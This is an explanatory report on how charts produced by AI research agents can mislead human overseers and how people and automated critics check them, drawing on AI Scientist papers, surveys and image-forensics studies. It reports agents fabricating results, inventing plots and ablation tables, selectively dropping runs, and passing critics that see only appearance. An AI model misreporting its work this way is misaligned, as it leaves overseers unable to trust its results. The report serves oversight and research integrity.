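# Figures produced by AI research agents: how they can mislead human overseers, and how they can be checked

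## What does a research figure show, and what does it leave out?

A research agent is an AI system that writes and runs code to carry out experiments or analyses and reports the results. Its reports usually contain figures such as bar charts, curves and scatter plots. The overseer is the person or institution that uses the report to decide whether to trust the work, fund it, publish it or let it continue, and the figures can strongly influence that decision. *Sea stack plots*, a paper on alternatives to the bar chart, cites research in which many readers treated figures as the most important part of a scientific paper, and some looked at them before reading any of the results text.

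To turn an experiment into a figure, a person or program discards failed measurements, averages the rest, copies the averages into a table, writes plotting code, adds a caption and summarizes the result in a sentence. Every step involves a choice and loses information. A scientist who makes these choices by hand remembers some of them, but an overseer who receives a finished figure from an agent has seen none of them.

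### An example with no real difference

Suppose an agent compares a new method of training image classifiers with an established one, the baseline. It scores each trained model by accuracy, the percentage of 10,000 test images that the model labels correctly. The agent does not know that both methods have the same true accuracy of 70%, meaning the average each would reach over an unlimited number of training runs.

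Most single runs will not score exactly 70%, because training involves chance. The network starts from random internal values and is trained on examples in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes both, so changing the seed slightly changes the model and its score. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one run's score and the average. Here it is 1 percentage point. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs score between 69% and 71%, and about one in twenty scores below 68% or above 72%.

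A standard deviation of one point is a little high for this kind of task. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three types of image classifier on three datasets, 50 times each, and found standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.69 points. Other measurements vary far more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds for certified local robustness, a provable guarantee that small changes to an input will not change a model's answer.

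A seed that scores higher by chance does not produce a better model. The same paper cites earlier work in which seeds that scored higher on one test set did no better on average on a second. Scores vary between seeds even when nothing else changes, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) calls this variation "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all". Any claimed improvement has to be distinguishable from this spread.

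### From raw data to headline

The agent trains each of the two methods with 20 seeds, for a total of 40 runs. Its raw data, the earliest output recorded before any filtering, averaging or plotting, are 400,000 marks of right or wrong, one for each image in each run. A run log records the commands, settings, outputs and failures. By this point the agent has already chosen what to save. If it saves only the final accuracy of each run, nobody can later find out which images the models got wrong, or whether the two methods fail on the same ones.

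Runs can also be excluded before a figure is drawn. Suppose three runs of the new method stopped early because the server ran out of memory. Dropping them is reasonable. Dropping three runs because their scores looked oddly low is harder to justify, since removing the three lowest of 20 would raise the average by about a quarter of a point. In code, the two decisions can look like the same one-line filter, and both leave a file with 17 rows and no sign that there were 20. Whole experiments are left out too. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, describes that field's published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked".

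Suppose the agent keeps all 40 runs and averages the scores for each method, getting 69.9% for the baseline and 70.2% for the new method. These two averages don't show how the individual scores were distributed. Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, showed four different datasets that would all produce the same bar graph. In one, a single outlier created the apparent difference between the groups. In another, the data seemed to fall into two separate clumps. They also reviewed 703 physiology papers and found bar graphs in 85.6% of them. A decade later, *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* still describes the practice as widespread.

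Statisticians use the standard error to measure how far an average can be trusted. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so with 20 runs and a standard deviation of 1 point it is 1/√20, or about 0.22 points. The standard error is easy to confuse with the standard deviation. Adding runs makes the average more reliable, but a further run will still miss 70% by a point or so.

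A 95% confidence interval is a range around the average, calculated from the standard error. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it by the fact that if researchers repeatedly compute such intervals in valid applications, 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. For the new method's 20 runs, the interval goes from about 69.7% to 70.7%. With three runs and the same standard deviation, it would extend about 2.5 points either side of the average, which is too wide to judge a gain of one point. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, shows that intervals are also wider with fewer runs in real training. Averaged over its tasks, the 95% interval extended either side of the mean score by about 90% of that score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the methods' intervals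 overlapped for most of training, and the ranking of the methods remained unresolved.

Now the agent writes a results table, and its reader wants to know whether 70.2 really beats 69.9. The standard approach starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference, which is true in this example. The standard error of the difference, which combines the uncertainty of both averages, is √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32 points. The observed gap of 0.3 is therefore about one standard error. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Here it is about 0.35, so two identical methods would produce a gap this large or larger in roughly a third of comparisons. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so this gap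 is far from significant.

People very often misread a p-value of 0.35 as a 35% chance that the methods are equal. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misunderstandings in every group, including researchers and people who teach statistics.

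A high p-value also doesn't establish that the methods are equally good. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that claims of equal performance often rest on a nonsignificant difference between two or three runs per method. They calculated that one such comparison, with two runs per method, had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence within the chosen margin. An 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal. In the running example, a formula from Huang implies that 20 runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 0.9 points. Detecting a gain of half a point as reliably would take about 63 runs per method.

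The table also tends to omit the provenance of its numbers, the record that traces each one back to the run that produced it. A cell that reads 70.2 does not show which 20 files went into it, or whether the accuracy was measured on the test images or on an easier set.

Plotting code then turns the table into a picture, and most of the choices at this step affect emphasis. If the vertical axis starts at zero, the bars for 69.9 and 70.2 look the same height. If it starts at 69.5, the second bar is 1.75 times as tall as the first. The error bars, thin lines that mark uncertainty, can also show different quantities. For the same runs, they would span two points as standard deviations, nearly one point as 95% confidence intervals and less than half a point as standard errors. Weissgerber and colleagues note that standard errors make groups look further apart, and that 77.6% of the papers with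 bar graphs used them. The finished image doesn't include the code, so nobody can see from a bar whether the program read its height from a results file or someone typed the number in.

A caption can restore some of this by giving the number of runs, the exclusions and the meaning of the error bars. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, quotes the 2024 wording of a checklist in which a machine-learning conference asks authors to state what source of variation the error bars capture and whether they are standard deviations or standard errors. The source matters as much as the choice between those two measures. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the usual error bar captured only the variation due to the particular 1,000 questions in the test, and the variation from retraining the model was roughly twice as large. Readers may not notice when this information is missing. In *Revealing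 undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, only a handful of students noticed that a graph did not indicate what kind of error bars it had.

The last step is the headline claim, "New training method improves accuracy." This is true of these 40 runs, whose averages differ by 0.3 points, but false of the methods themselves. The headline reduces 400,000 marks to five words and omits the uncertainty.

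### Three ways for a figure to fail

None of the steps so far involved a false number, and a careful caption could have kept the figure from misleading readers. More serious problems can occur, and they differ in where the fault lies.

Sometimes the numbers in a figure are unsupported. Fabrication here means reporting a result that no experiment produced, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. Misattribution means reporting a number that exists in the files but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a typical case of fabrication in which an agent asked to reproduce a published result copies the number from the paper instead of obtaining it from a run. The repository can contain working code and look entirely plausible, as would a bar chart of the copied number, even though the code never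 produced it.

Selective reporting uses real numbers. It means showing some of the results obtained and leaving out others because of how they came out. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in January 1986, managers considered whether cold weather endangered the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they compared the temperatures only of those earlier flights on which the seals had suffered heat damage. Those flights ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit and showed no obvious pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights go back in. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage, against three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above. The Commission printed both versions as plots, and every point in the misleading one is accurate. (Its report describes the managers'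 comparison without saying that they looked at a plot.)

A figure can also mislead when its numbers are real and complete. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-5 model in August 2025, the livestream included a bar chart of benchmark scores. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%, which was the same height as the bar for 30.8%. Anyone who compared the bars with their printed labels could see this distortion. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly subtler ones affect readers.

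### Honest mistakes, and what the image cannot settle

Figures like these can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed the charts on staff who "were working late and were very tired". The Challenger Commission found that neither NASA nor its contractor had carried out the analysis that would have revealed the link with temperature. An agent's script can select results without any decision to do so, for instance by retrying a run until the score improves and overwriting the earlier scores each time. Intent matters for blame, and perhaps for predicting whether the problem will recur, but an honest mistake can equally lead an overseer to pay for a larger trial of a method that does not work.

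Statistics don't protect readers against selective reporting. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it at once, including the assumption that nobody used the results to choose which analyses to present. A very small p-value may therefore mean that the null hypothesis is false, or that someone picked the result because its p-value was small.

Suppose the agent's figure shows the baseline at 70.0% and the new method at 71.1%, with a noticeably shorter error bar on the new method and a p-value below 0.001. The new method may be better and more consistent. The agent may instead have invented the new method's scores, or trained the new method with 60 seeds and plotted only the best 20, which would raise the average to about 71.1% and shorten the error bar by removing the low scores. In all three cases, the plotting code receives the same table and produces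 an identical image. An overseer can sometimes spot an impossible value, but if nothing in the figure is visibly wrong, the overseer can't tell from it which of the three happened.

A misleading drawing often leaves evidence on the page, such as a label that does not match its bar or an axis that starts at 69.5. The evidence of invented or selected results is in the raw data and the run log, which overseers often cannot access. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces that would let an outsider match a reported number to a run.

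## How do AI research agents make figures, and who looks at them?

A research agent makes a figure much as a graduate student would, by writing a short program that reads saved results and passes them to a plotting library. The student then looks at the plot, shows it to a supervisor and may have to defend it. The automated systems with the fullest public descriptions do machine-learning research, where every experiment runs on a computer. In these systems, either another AI model checks the figure first or nobody does, and people mostly see it once it is part of a finished paper.

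### The AI Scientist could not see its own plots

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) presented *The AI Scientist*, which they called the first system to automate a whole machine-learning project, from the idea to the written paper. It is old for this field, but its successor kept much of its layout.

A person supplied a template containing working code for a small experiment, such as training a language model on the works of Shakespeare, and a simple plotting script. A language model proposed a change to the experiment, and Aider, a coding assistant that runs on a language model, made the change. Aider could run up to five rounds of experiments. If the code crashed or ran too long, the system sent back the error and let Aider try again, up to four times. After each experiment, Aider received the results as text and took notes, as in a lab journal. At the end, the system told Aider to edit the plotting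 script to draw the paper's figures, and Aider recorded in a note what each plot contained. Aider then wrote the paper from the notes and the saved plots.

The system had no vision, so it wrote about its plots from its own notes. The automated reviewer that graded the paper read only the text of the PDF. If a plotting script ran without crashing, the system got no further feedback on how the plot looked or whether it was accurate. Lu and colleagues report that some plots were unreadable. In one of the ten papers they selected for discussion, the system had invented a plot. In another, the new method scored about the same as the baseline, but its figures seemed to show fewer stray points, a possible improvement that the system could not see.

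The human authors did the accuracy checks. In the paper they studied most closely, they compared the main results table with the experiment logs and found that every number matched, including the rounding. The text about the numbers was less reliable, and described a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better.

The system also sometimes made up an entire table of ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. An early version of the writing prompt required ablations in every paper, but the computing budget was sometimes too small to run them. Lu and colleagues responded by instructing the system to include only results it had directly observed. They say this resolved the problem, and it may have, but someone still has to compare the paper with the logs to find out whether the model followed the instruction.

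### A critic that sees the picture but not the data

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the system that no longer needs a template. A language model writes the experiment from scratch, and the system runs many variants in parallel, arranged as a tree in which promising experiments become starting points for further ones. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described the system in *Nature* in March. A preprint with the same title (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) lists the models that do each job. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, OpenAI's o3 criticizes it, and GPT-4o, a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text), looks at the plots.

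Each experiment in the tree produces its figures in four steps:

1. The coding model writes a plan and a program, and the system runs the program. If it crashes, the system labels the experiment "buggy" and stops there.
2. The program saves its measurements, such as the error on training and validation data, as numerical files.
3. The agent writes a second program, which reads those files and draws the plots.
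4. The vision-language model examines the plots. If it flags a problem such as an unclear label, a missing legend or a misleading display, the system labels the whole experiment buggy and stores the criticism for a later attempt at repair.

This clearly improves on the first version, because the system now has a standard way to plot saved files and a model that looks at the plots. For the final paper, a model is prompted to write one script that redraws all the figures from the saved files, without inventing data. However, the prompt also allows the script to include single numbers copied from written summaries of the experiments, which a language model appears to write. The height of a bar may therefore come from a results file or from a number that one model wrote in a summary and another copied into the script.

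When the critic reviews a figure for the manuscript, it receives the image, the caption, the paper's abstract and the passages that mention the figure. Its instructions are to describe the image, judge whether the caption matches and suggest improvements. It can therefore check the figure's appearance and whether the text agrees with the image, for example whether a line that the caption describes as falling actually falls. It does not receive the data files or the run log, so it cannot check whether the figure matches the data.

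The critic cannot tell whether the line is the right one. In the earlier example of an agent that plotted only its best 20 runs, the critic could point out that the caption doesn't define the error bars, but it could not discover that runs were left out. A figure that passed this review is likely to be tidier, but an overseer has hardly any more reason to believe its numbers are real.

Plots also influence which research the system pursues. To choose which working experiment to build on, it has GPT-4o rank the candidates on several factors, including measured performance and plot quality, so a good-looking figure can give an experiment an advantage. Later, when the system trims the paper to length, it is prompted to remove figures that "do not effectively communicate meaningful patterns". This is ordinary editorial advice for a four-page paper, but an experiment that found no effect will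 often produce a figure with no pattern, so the rule could cause unintended selective reporting. Checking whether it does would require comparing the discarded figures with the ones the system kept.

After each stage, however, the system repeats the best experiment with different random seeds, and a separate script plots the mean and standard deviation of the repeats. It makes sense to run the repeats after choosing the best experiment, because one that was chosen partly through luck will tend to score lower when repeated.

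### What the critic missed

The team tested the second version by submitting three papers it had written to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop was for negative and unexpected results, and its reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system. One of the three papers averaged 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

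People selected the ideas and manuscripts for these papers, but nobody edited the code, figures or text. The team picked three of about forty ideas that the system generated, ran the full process several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript from each set of runs. The criteria included whether the code correctly implemented the idea (Yamada et al., 2026). A busy overseer would not give every output this much scrutiny.

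The accepted paper tested whether an extra penalty during training would help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, and found that it mostly did not. When the team reviewed the paper, they found that one caption misinterpreted the validation loss, a measure of error on examples held back from training. Another figure showed one type of network clearly outperforming a second type, which contradicted the paper's claims. Both errors are mismatches between text and figure, which the vision-language model was meant to catch.

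The team found a more serious problem by reading the code. The training and test sets overlapped by about 57%, so a model could have scored well partly by remembering examples from training. The team also doubted a reported accuracy of 100%. Their extra tests suggested that the task was too easy, and accuracy fell significantly when they made it harder. Even a perfectly accurate plot of the saved results would not have shown these problems. According to the summary in the 2025 report by Yamada and colleagues, the workshop reviewers asked for a better justification of the method, more types of network and a wider range of tasks, but raised none of these problems.

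This is a single paper made with models that are now well out of date, so it is weak evidence of how often a critic misses such errors today. A newer vision-language model would probably catch more of the caption mistakes, but no model could find the overlap by looking at the figure.

The 2026 paper still lists duplicated figures among the system's common failures, although the second version has a step for detecting them. It also describes an Automated Reviewer, a language model that reads the finished PDF and recommends acceptance or rejection. The team tested it on papers whose conference decisions were known. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 69% for papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% for papers from 2025. The comparable score for human reviewers was also 66%, based on an experiment in which two committees judged the same submissions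 to a different conference.

The Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers have similar averages but make different types of error. The Automated Reviewer recommended accepting 45% of the rejected papers in the older set and 52% in the newer one, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. It turned down far fewer good papers than they did, 17% compared with 52%. That balance might suit an overseer who wants to avoid missing a good idea, but it should not satisfy one who wants to keep out bad results. The test also measured how well the reviewer predicts a conference's decisions, not how well it judges whether results are true.

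### Agent Laboratory and the systems of 2026

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a person's research idea and assigns the work to language models with job titles such as "PhD" and "Postdoc". A module called mle-solver writes the experiment code and generates figures from the results. Another language model scores each program from 0 to 1, based on the research plan, the code and the program's output. The score measures how closely the work follows the plan. It doesn't measure how a figure looks or, directly, whether its numbers are right. In some runs, every method tested had 0% accuracy, and mle-solver ran out of steps without fixing the problem.

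Agent Laboratory also used automated reviewers, and compared their scores with people's. Ten PhD student volunteers each read three papers from a set of 15 that the system had written without human involvement. They gave an average overall score of 3.8 out of 10, compared with 6.1 from the automated reviewers. Papers accepted at the conference whose guidelines they were using average about 5.9. For presentation, the students gave an average of 2.5 out of 4 and the automated reviewers 3.2. These numbers are rough, because each paper had only about two human readers, and they rate whole papers, not figures. Schmidgall and colleagues do concede that Agent Laboratory's figures were of lower quality than those of The AI Scientist, even though Agent Laboratory's papers got higher automated scores.

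They also tried a "co-pilot" mode, in which a researcher reviews the work after each stage and either approves it or sends it back with notes. Outside evaluators gave these papers an average of 4.38 out of 10, an improvement of 0.58. When asked how the system could serve their research better, some of the researchers wanted an easier way to inspect intermediate results, which suggests that even people who reviewed every stage had trouble seeing how the output was produced.

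More recent systems handle more of the process. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) tabulates what people supplied to each system and how the results were assessed. ScientistTwo, from 2026, takes problems from published papers, along with their datasets and metrics. It produces the ideas, code, experiments, ablations and paper, then simulates the peer review and the authors' reply. AI reviewers assess the output, and people score a subset of it. The table lists a different check for Grounded autonomous research, a computational-physics system that spends six days on a manuscript. Its results have to pass "numerical consistency gates". The name suggests that work cannot continue past these points unless the numbers agree with one another. Such a check is aimed at accuracy, but consistent numbers can still come from a badly designed experiment.

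Checks from outside the system are rare. Ding and colleagues identified nine research systems that run in a closed loop, using their own results to decide what to do next without waiting for a person. In seven of them, the loop just reran things mechanically. The eighth system's developers claimed that its loop validated its results but offered no external check. The ninth tested its results against physical measurements, but it was a materials-science system that predates language-model agents. Ding and colleagues warn that a second coder agreed less often with their ratings of autonomy than with simpler facts such as whether the code was public, so these counts are best treated as rough.

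The same survey describes the "Robot Scientist" program, which automated experiments in yeast genetics about two decades ago. It recorded its hypotheses and where its results came from in machine-readable form, so an outsider could trace each claim. Today's agents are far more capable and can work on a much wider range of questions, but many are harder to audit than it was.

### How people check charts that a model made

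Because so much of the automated feedback concerns appearance, much depends on what people do with the charts they receive. There is little direct evidence about the overseers of research agents. The closest is *Vibe Analysis* (Spivak, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 18 data-visualization practitioners in eight countries, conducted in September and October 2025. All used language models in their work, mostly through chat tools that they directed step by step. They were more closely involved, and more expert in charts, than many overseers would be.

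Most said they did not fully trust the models, and they described various checks. The counts below overlap because one person could mention several checks.

| Check | Practitioners who mentioned it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 |
| Spot-checking a few data points | 5 |
| Comparing descriptive statistics, such as the minimum and maximum | 5 |
| Running the code that the model wrote | 4 |
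| Checking against the raw data | 3 |
| Asking a language model to check or run tests | 3 |
| Reading through the code | 2 |

Spivak and colleagues caution that these numbers are not estimates for the whole profession. The numbers also depend on what people chose to mention in conversations that averaged 28 minutes, so some of the other 15 may sometimes check the raw data without having said so. The order is still plausible, because the most popular check takes the least effort and needs only the picture.

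People do catch some mistakes by looking at the figures. One participant got a temperature map that showed hot areas in blue and cold areas in red. Another asked for a map with certain US states shaded, and the model left one out. When the participant asked it to add the missing state, the model also shaded the eastern seaboard, and after the next correction it added the Canadian provinces. The participant gave up and finished the map by hand.

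Other mistakes are not visible. One practitioner said that the most common error was code that runs but gives slightly wrong results, for instance by grouping the data incorrectly or using an unsuitable default setting. The results "usually look very fine at first glance". If that experience is typical, the favorite check is poorly suited to catching the most common error. A spot check has a better chance if the person happens to pick an affected data point. Comparing the minimum and maximum with those of the source data would reveal out-of-range values, which another participant had seen a model invent, but could easily miss swapped group labels. One participant would trust a final result only after going through the code line by line.

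Not everyone can check a chart by reading its code. Chat tools often return a chart without the code that produced it, and some of the practitioners worked in Excel or Tableau and did not write code. A research agent has to save its plotting script somewhere, so an overseer with access to the files can read it or pay someone else to.

Checking also uses up some of the time the model saved. Fourteen of the 18 participants named efficiency as a benefit of working with language models, but participants also said the output took time to review and correct. Ten said they shared a model's results only after modifying or verifying them, four kept them for internal use, and the remaining four shared them openly.

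## What problems did scientific figures have before research agents?

Editors and volunteers have been checking human scientists' figures for more than twenty years, and most of their measurements concern photographs. In much of biology, a photograph is the result of the experiment. A Western blot, for example, tests for a particular protein. The scientist separates a sample's proteins by size on a gel, transfers them to a membrane and stains the protein of interest, which shows up as a dark band. Each sample has its own column, called a lane. A darker band means more of the protein, so someone who copies a band from one lane to another is inventing a measurement.

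### Duplicated photographs in 20,000 papers

The usual reference point is *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016). Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, checked 20,621 papers by eye for photographs that appeared more than once in a paper while supposedly showing different experiments. The papers came from 40 journals, were published from 1995 to 2014, and contained the words "Western blot". Her two coauthors independently reviewed each suspected case, and a paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did about 90% of the time.

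They found inappropriate duplications in 782 papers, or 3.8%. The table counts each paper once, under its most serious problem.

| Problem | Papers | Share of the 782 |
|---|---|---|
| The same image used twice, unchanged | 230 | 29% |
| Overlapping images, with one shifted, rotated or flipped | 356 | 46% |
| Images altered, for instance by copying bands or cells | 196 | 25% |

An author can easily insert the same file twice by mistake, but rotating an image or copying a single band usually takes deliberate effort. Bik and colleagues concluded that at least half of the problematic papers, or about 2% of all the papers they screened, showed signs of deliberate manipulation. This is an informed guess, because they could not establish anyone's intent. Overlapping images, for example, could come from a scientist who photographed one slide twice and mislabeled a file. Altered images are harder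 to explain as mistakes, and they appeared in just under 1% of all the papers.

For 559 of the problematic papers, the team also checked other papers by the same first and last authors. In 39% of these cases, it found at least one more paper with duplicated images. This repetition is consistent with either dishonesty or a careless way of assembling figures.

Other samples give very different rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) reports problems in 40% of animal studies of subarachnoid hemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. It also lists earlier estimates, including 6.1% for the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, 19% for animal studies of depression and more than 25% for a sample from the journal *Bioengineered*. Because the rates vary so much, 3.8% is best read as the rate for one large set of papers. It is probably too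 low even for that set, since the team looked only for duplication within a paper and could have missed cases.

### Broken rules and changed conclusions

*The Journal of Cell Biology* had the lowest rate in the 2016 study, at 0.3%. It had been checking images since 2002, when it moved to electronic files and its managing editor, Mike Rossner, came across manipulated images in a submission. Its rules let authors brighten a whole image but not a single band, and required them to mark where they had joined pieces of different gels.

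*Ensuring the Integrity of Research Data*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report, says that the editors screened 1,869 accepted papers over about five years and found that more than a quarter contained at least one image that broke the rules. In the vast majority of these papers, the manipulation did not affect how the data should be interpreted, and the journal published them after the authors corrected the figures. In 18 papers, about 1% of those screened, the editors compared the figures with the original data, decided that the manipulation did affect the interpretation, and revoked the acceptance.

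News reports described that 1% as fraud. *Now you see it; now you think you see it* (2006), a wire story, quotes the journal's editor, Ira Mellman, as saying that in 1% of cases "authors have engaged in fraud". But according to the National Academies, the journal's editors did not consider intent, so the 1% doesn't establish fraud. While the 25% mainly measures how often scientists tidied up their pictures, the 1% measures how often a manipulated image changed the result, which is arguably what a reader most needs to know.

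The checks seem to have worked by catching bad images, and there is little sign that they discouraged authors from submitting them. The National Academies note that the rate of manipulation the editors saw did not fall over the five years. *Journals Find Fakery in Many Images Submitted to Support Research* (Young, 2008) reports that screening added about 30 minutes per paper. Screening also protected only the journal that did it. Rossner told Young that another journal later published one of the rejected papers with the same problems.

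### How checkers spot a doctored photograph

Photographs of experiments contain accidental detail such as grain, dust, smudges and an uneven background. Two separate experiments will almost never produce the same speckles in the same places, so a repeated pattern is strong evidence of a copy.

A person checking by eye looks for these repeats, then changes the brightness and contrast to bring out faint detail. *The 1-h fraud detection challenge* shows how this can reveal the outline of a box that someone has pasted into a microscope image. In *Hwang case review committee misses the mark* (2007), Rossner applied the technique to a fraudulent stem-cell paper by the South Korean researcher Woo Suk Hwang, which *Science* had published in 2005. One figure showed four nearly black panels, supposedly of four different cell lines. A simple tonal adjustment revealed that the two middle panels were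 the same image. Rossner conceded that the journal might still have published the paper if the authors had blamed a clerical error, but its editors would at least have asked questions.

Splicing, or joining pieces of different images, often leaves an abrupt vertical change in the background between two lanes. Bik and colleagues saw such joins but did not count them as problems, because a scientist may have cut out an irrelevant lane. Brightening or darkening only part of an image can leave a patch whose background does not match its surroundings. Raising the contrast of the whole image too far erases faint bands along with the background, and a viewer cannot tell from the picture what was lost.

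Software does much the same work on a larger scale. *Towards a Systematic Screening Tool for Quality Assurance and Semiautomatic Fraud Detection* describes the basic idea of treating an image as a grid of numbers and searching it for similar areas. Commercial tools such as Imagetwin and Proofig can recognize flipped or rotated copies, as *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* explains, and they also compare each image with millions of published ones.

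The American Society for Microbiology tested the Imagetwin software on its 15 journals for a year from March 2023. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening raised concerns about 410 of 2,627 accepted manuscripts. Of these, 248 involved duplication, 125 undisclosed splicing and 37 uneven enhancement. An image specialist looked at every match the software found, then overlaid the two images in Photoshop and subtracted one from the other, which turned identical areas black. The most common explanations for duplication were forgotten placeholder images and control images that authors had reused on purpose. The society revoked six acceptances because the authors could not supply the original data or a satisfactory explanation.

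Chaturvedi and colleagues put the duplication rate at 3.9% and conclude that the problem has not grown since the 2016 study. They divided the 248 manuscripts with duplicated images by 6,416 accepted manuscripts, but the pilot screened only 2,627, which makes the rate 9.4% among those screened. The higher rate does not show that duplication has increased, because the society also counted images copied from earlier articles and some reused controls, which Bik and colleagues left out.

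All these methods need an image with enough random detail to make a match meaningful. They also need a file that still contains that detail, which heavy compression can destroy, and the other copy, either in the same paper or in a database. A match shows only that two images share a source. To find out which experiment the image came from, an editor has to ask for the raw data.

### Why charts leave fewer traces

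A bar chart drawn by code has none of this accidental detail. The plotting library gives every bar the same clean edges and flat color, so two bars look alike whether or not their data are related. An invented score leaves no visible trace, because the script draws whatever is in the results table. Someone can therefore fake a chart by changing a number before the chart is drawn, without having to tamper with an image as they would to fake a blot.

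Neither of the large counts covers such charts. Bik and colleagues excluded bar graphs and line graphs, and Imagetwin could not detect problems in graphs during the society's pilot. The 3.8% rate therefore cannot be used to estimate how often charts contain invented numbers, in papers by humans or by agents.

Some charts contain enough detail to reveal copying. Bik and colleagues examined plots from flow cytometry, in which a machine measures cells one at a time and plots each as a dot. In some papers, whole regions of dots matched between supposedly different samples, although someone had added or removed dots elsewhere. A pattern of thousands of scattered points can identify a dataset. The same should apply to a training curve that shows every small fluctuation, since two separate runs would be very unlikely to fluctuate in exactly the same way. Comparing curves would therefore catch a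 copied one, but not one invented with fresh random noise.

Checkers can also test whether reported numbers agree with one another. The program Statcheck recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed in a paper and flags any that do not match. It can expose typing errors and careless fabrication, but not invented data that someone has run through a real statistical test, because those numbers will agree.

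### Bar charts that hide the data

A bar chart can also mislead without any tampering, because a bar doesn't show how the individual scores are spread. The table below gives the percentage scores from five runs of each of three imaginary training methods.

| Method | Scores of the five runs | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68.0, 69.0, 70.0, 71.0, 72.0 | 70.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 69.2, 69.3, 69.3, 69.4, 72.8 | 70.0 | 0.7 |
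| C | 68.2, 68.3, 71.1, 71.2, 71.2 | 70.0 | 0.7 |

All three methods would produce the same bar with the same error bar. Method A's scores are evenly spread. One unusually good run raises method B's average, which would otherwise be 69.3%. Method C's runs fall into two groups, perhaps because some used a different setting, and none scored close to 70%. These patterns might lead an overseer to repeat method B and look for a bug in method C, but the bar chart doesn't show them.

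Bar charts leave out even more when the measurements come in pairs, such as the same patients before and after treatment. Weissgerber and colleagues plotted three paired datasets whose bar charts would look almost identical. In the first, every subject's value rose. In the second, the values showed no consistent change, and in the third, some subjects seemed to respond while others did not. A doctor choosing a treatment would draw a different conclusion from each dataset.

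The simplest remedy is to plot every measurement as a dot, which is practical because experiments are often small. In the typical physiology paper that Weissgerber and colleagues reviewed, the smallest group in any figure had only four observations, yet only 13.4% of the papers included such a plot. By 2017, many journals had begun requiring authors to show how their data were distributed (Weissgerber, Savic and colleagues, 2017, *Data visualization, bar naked*). Progress has been limited. Riedel, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Replacing bar graphs of continuous data with more informative graphics*, used software to classify the graphs in 227,998 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that authors used bar graphs incorrectly, for continuous measurements, more often than correctly, for counts or proportions.

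Weissgerber and colleagues partly blamed Excel for the habit of drawing bar graphs without individual data points, because it made bar graphs easy and dot plots hard. Research agents have less excuse, since an agent that writes plotting code can add the points with a line or two if it saved them.

### People who forge images with AI

Image generators have made it easier for people to fake photographs of experiments, either by creating a picture of something that never happened or by altering a real picture. This is a separate problem from research agents misreporting their own work, which they may do with ordinary plotting code alone.

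In April 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a paper over a clinical image that had been manipulated with AI, according to AIhub's *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals* (2026). A social media post reproduced in Live Science's *AI images are more convincing than ever* told readers to look at the numbers on the ruler in the picture. A forgery can have convincing texture and still get a simple fact wrong.

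The usual forensic checks often fail on AI-generated images. Editing a photograph by hand tends to leave repeated blocks of pixels or mismatched compression. An image generator produces the whole picture at once, with new random noise, so there may be no duplicate to find, as Bitesize Bio explains.

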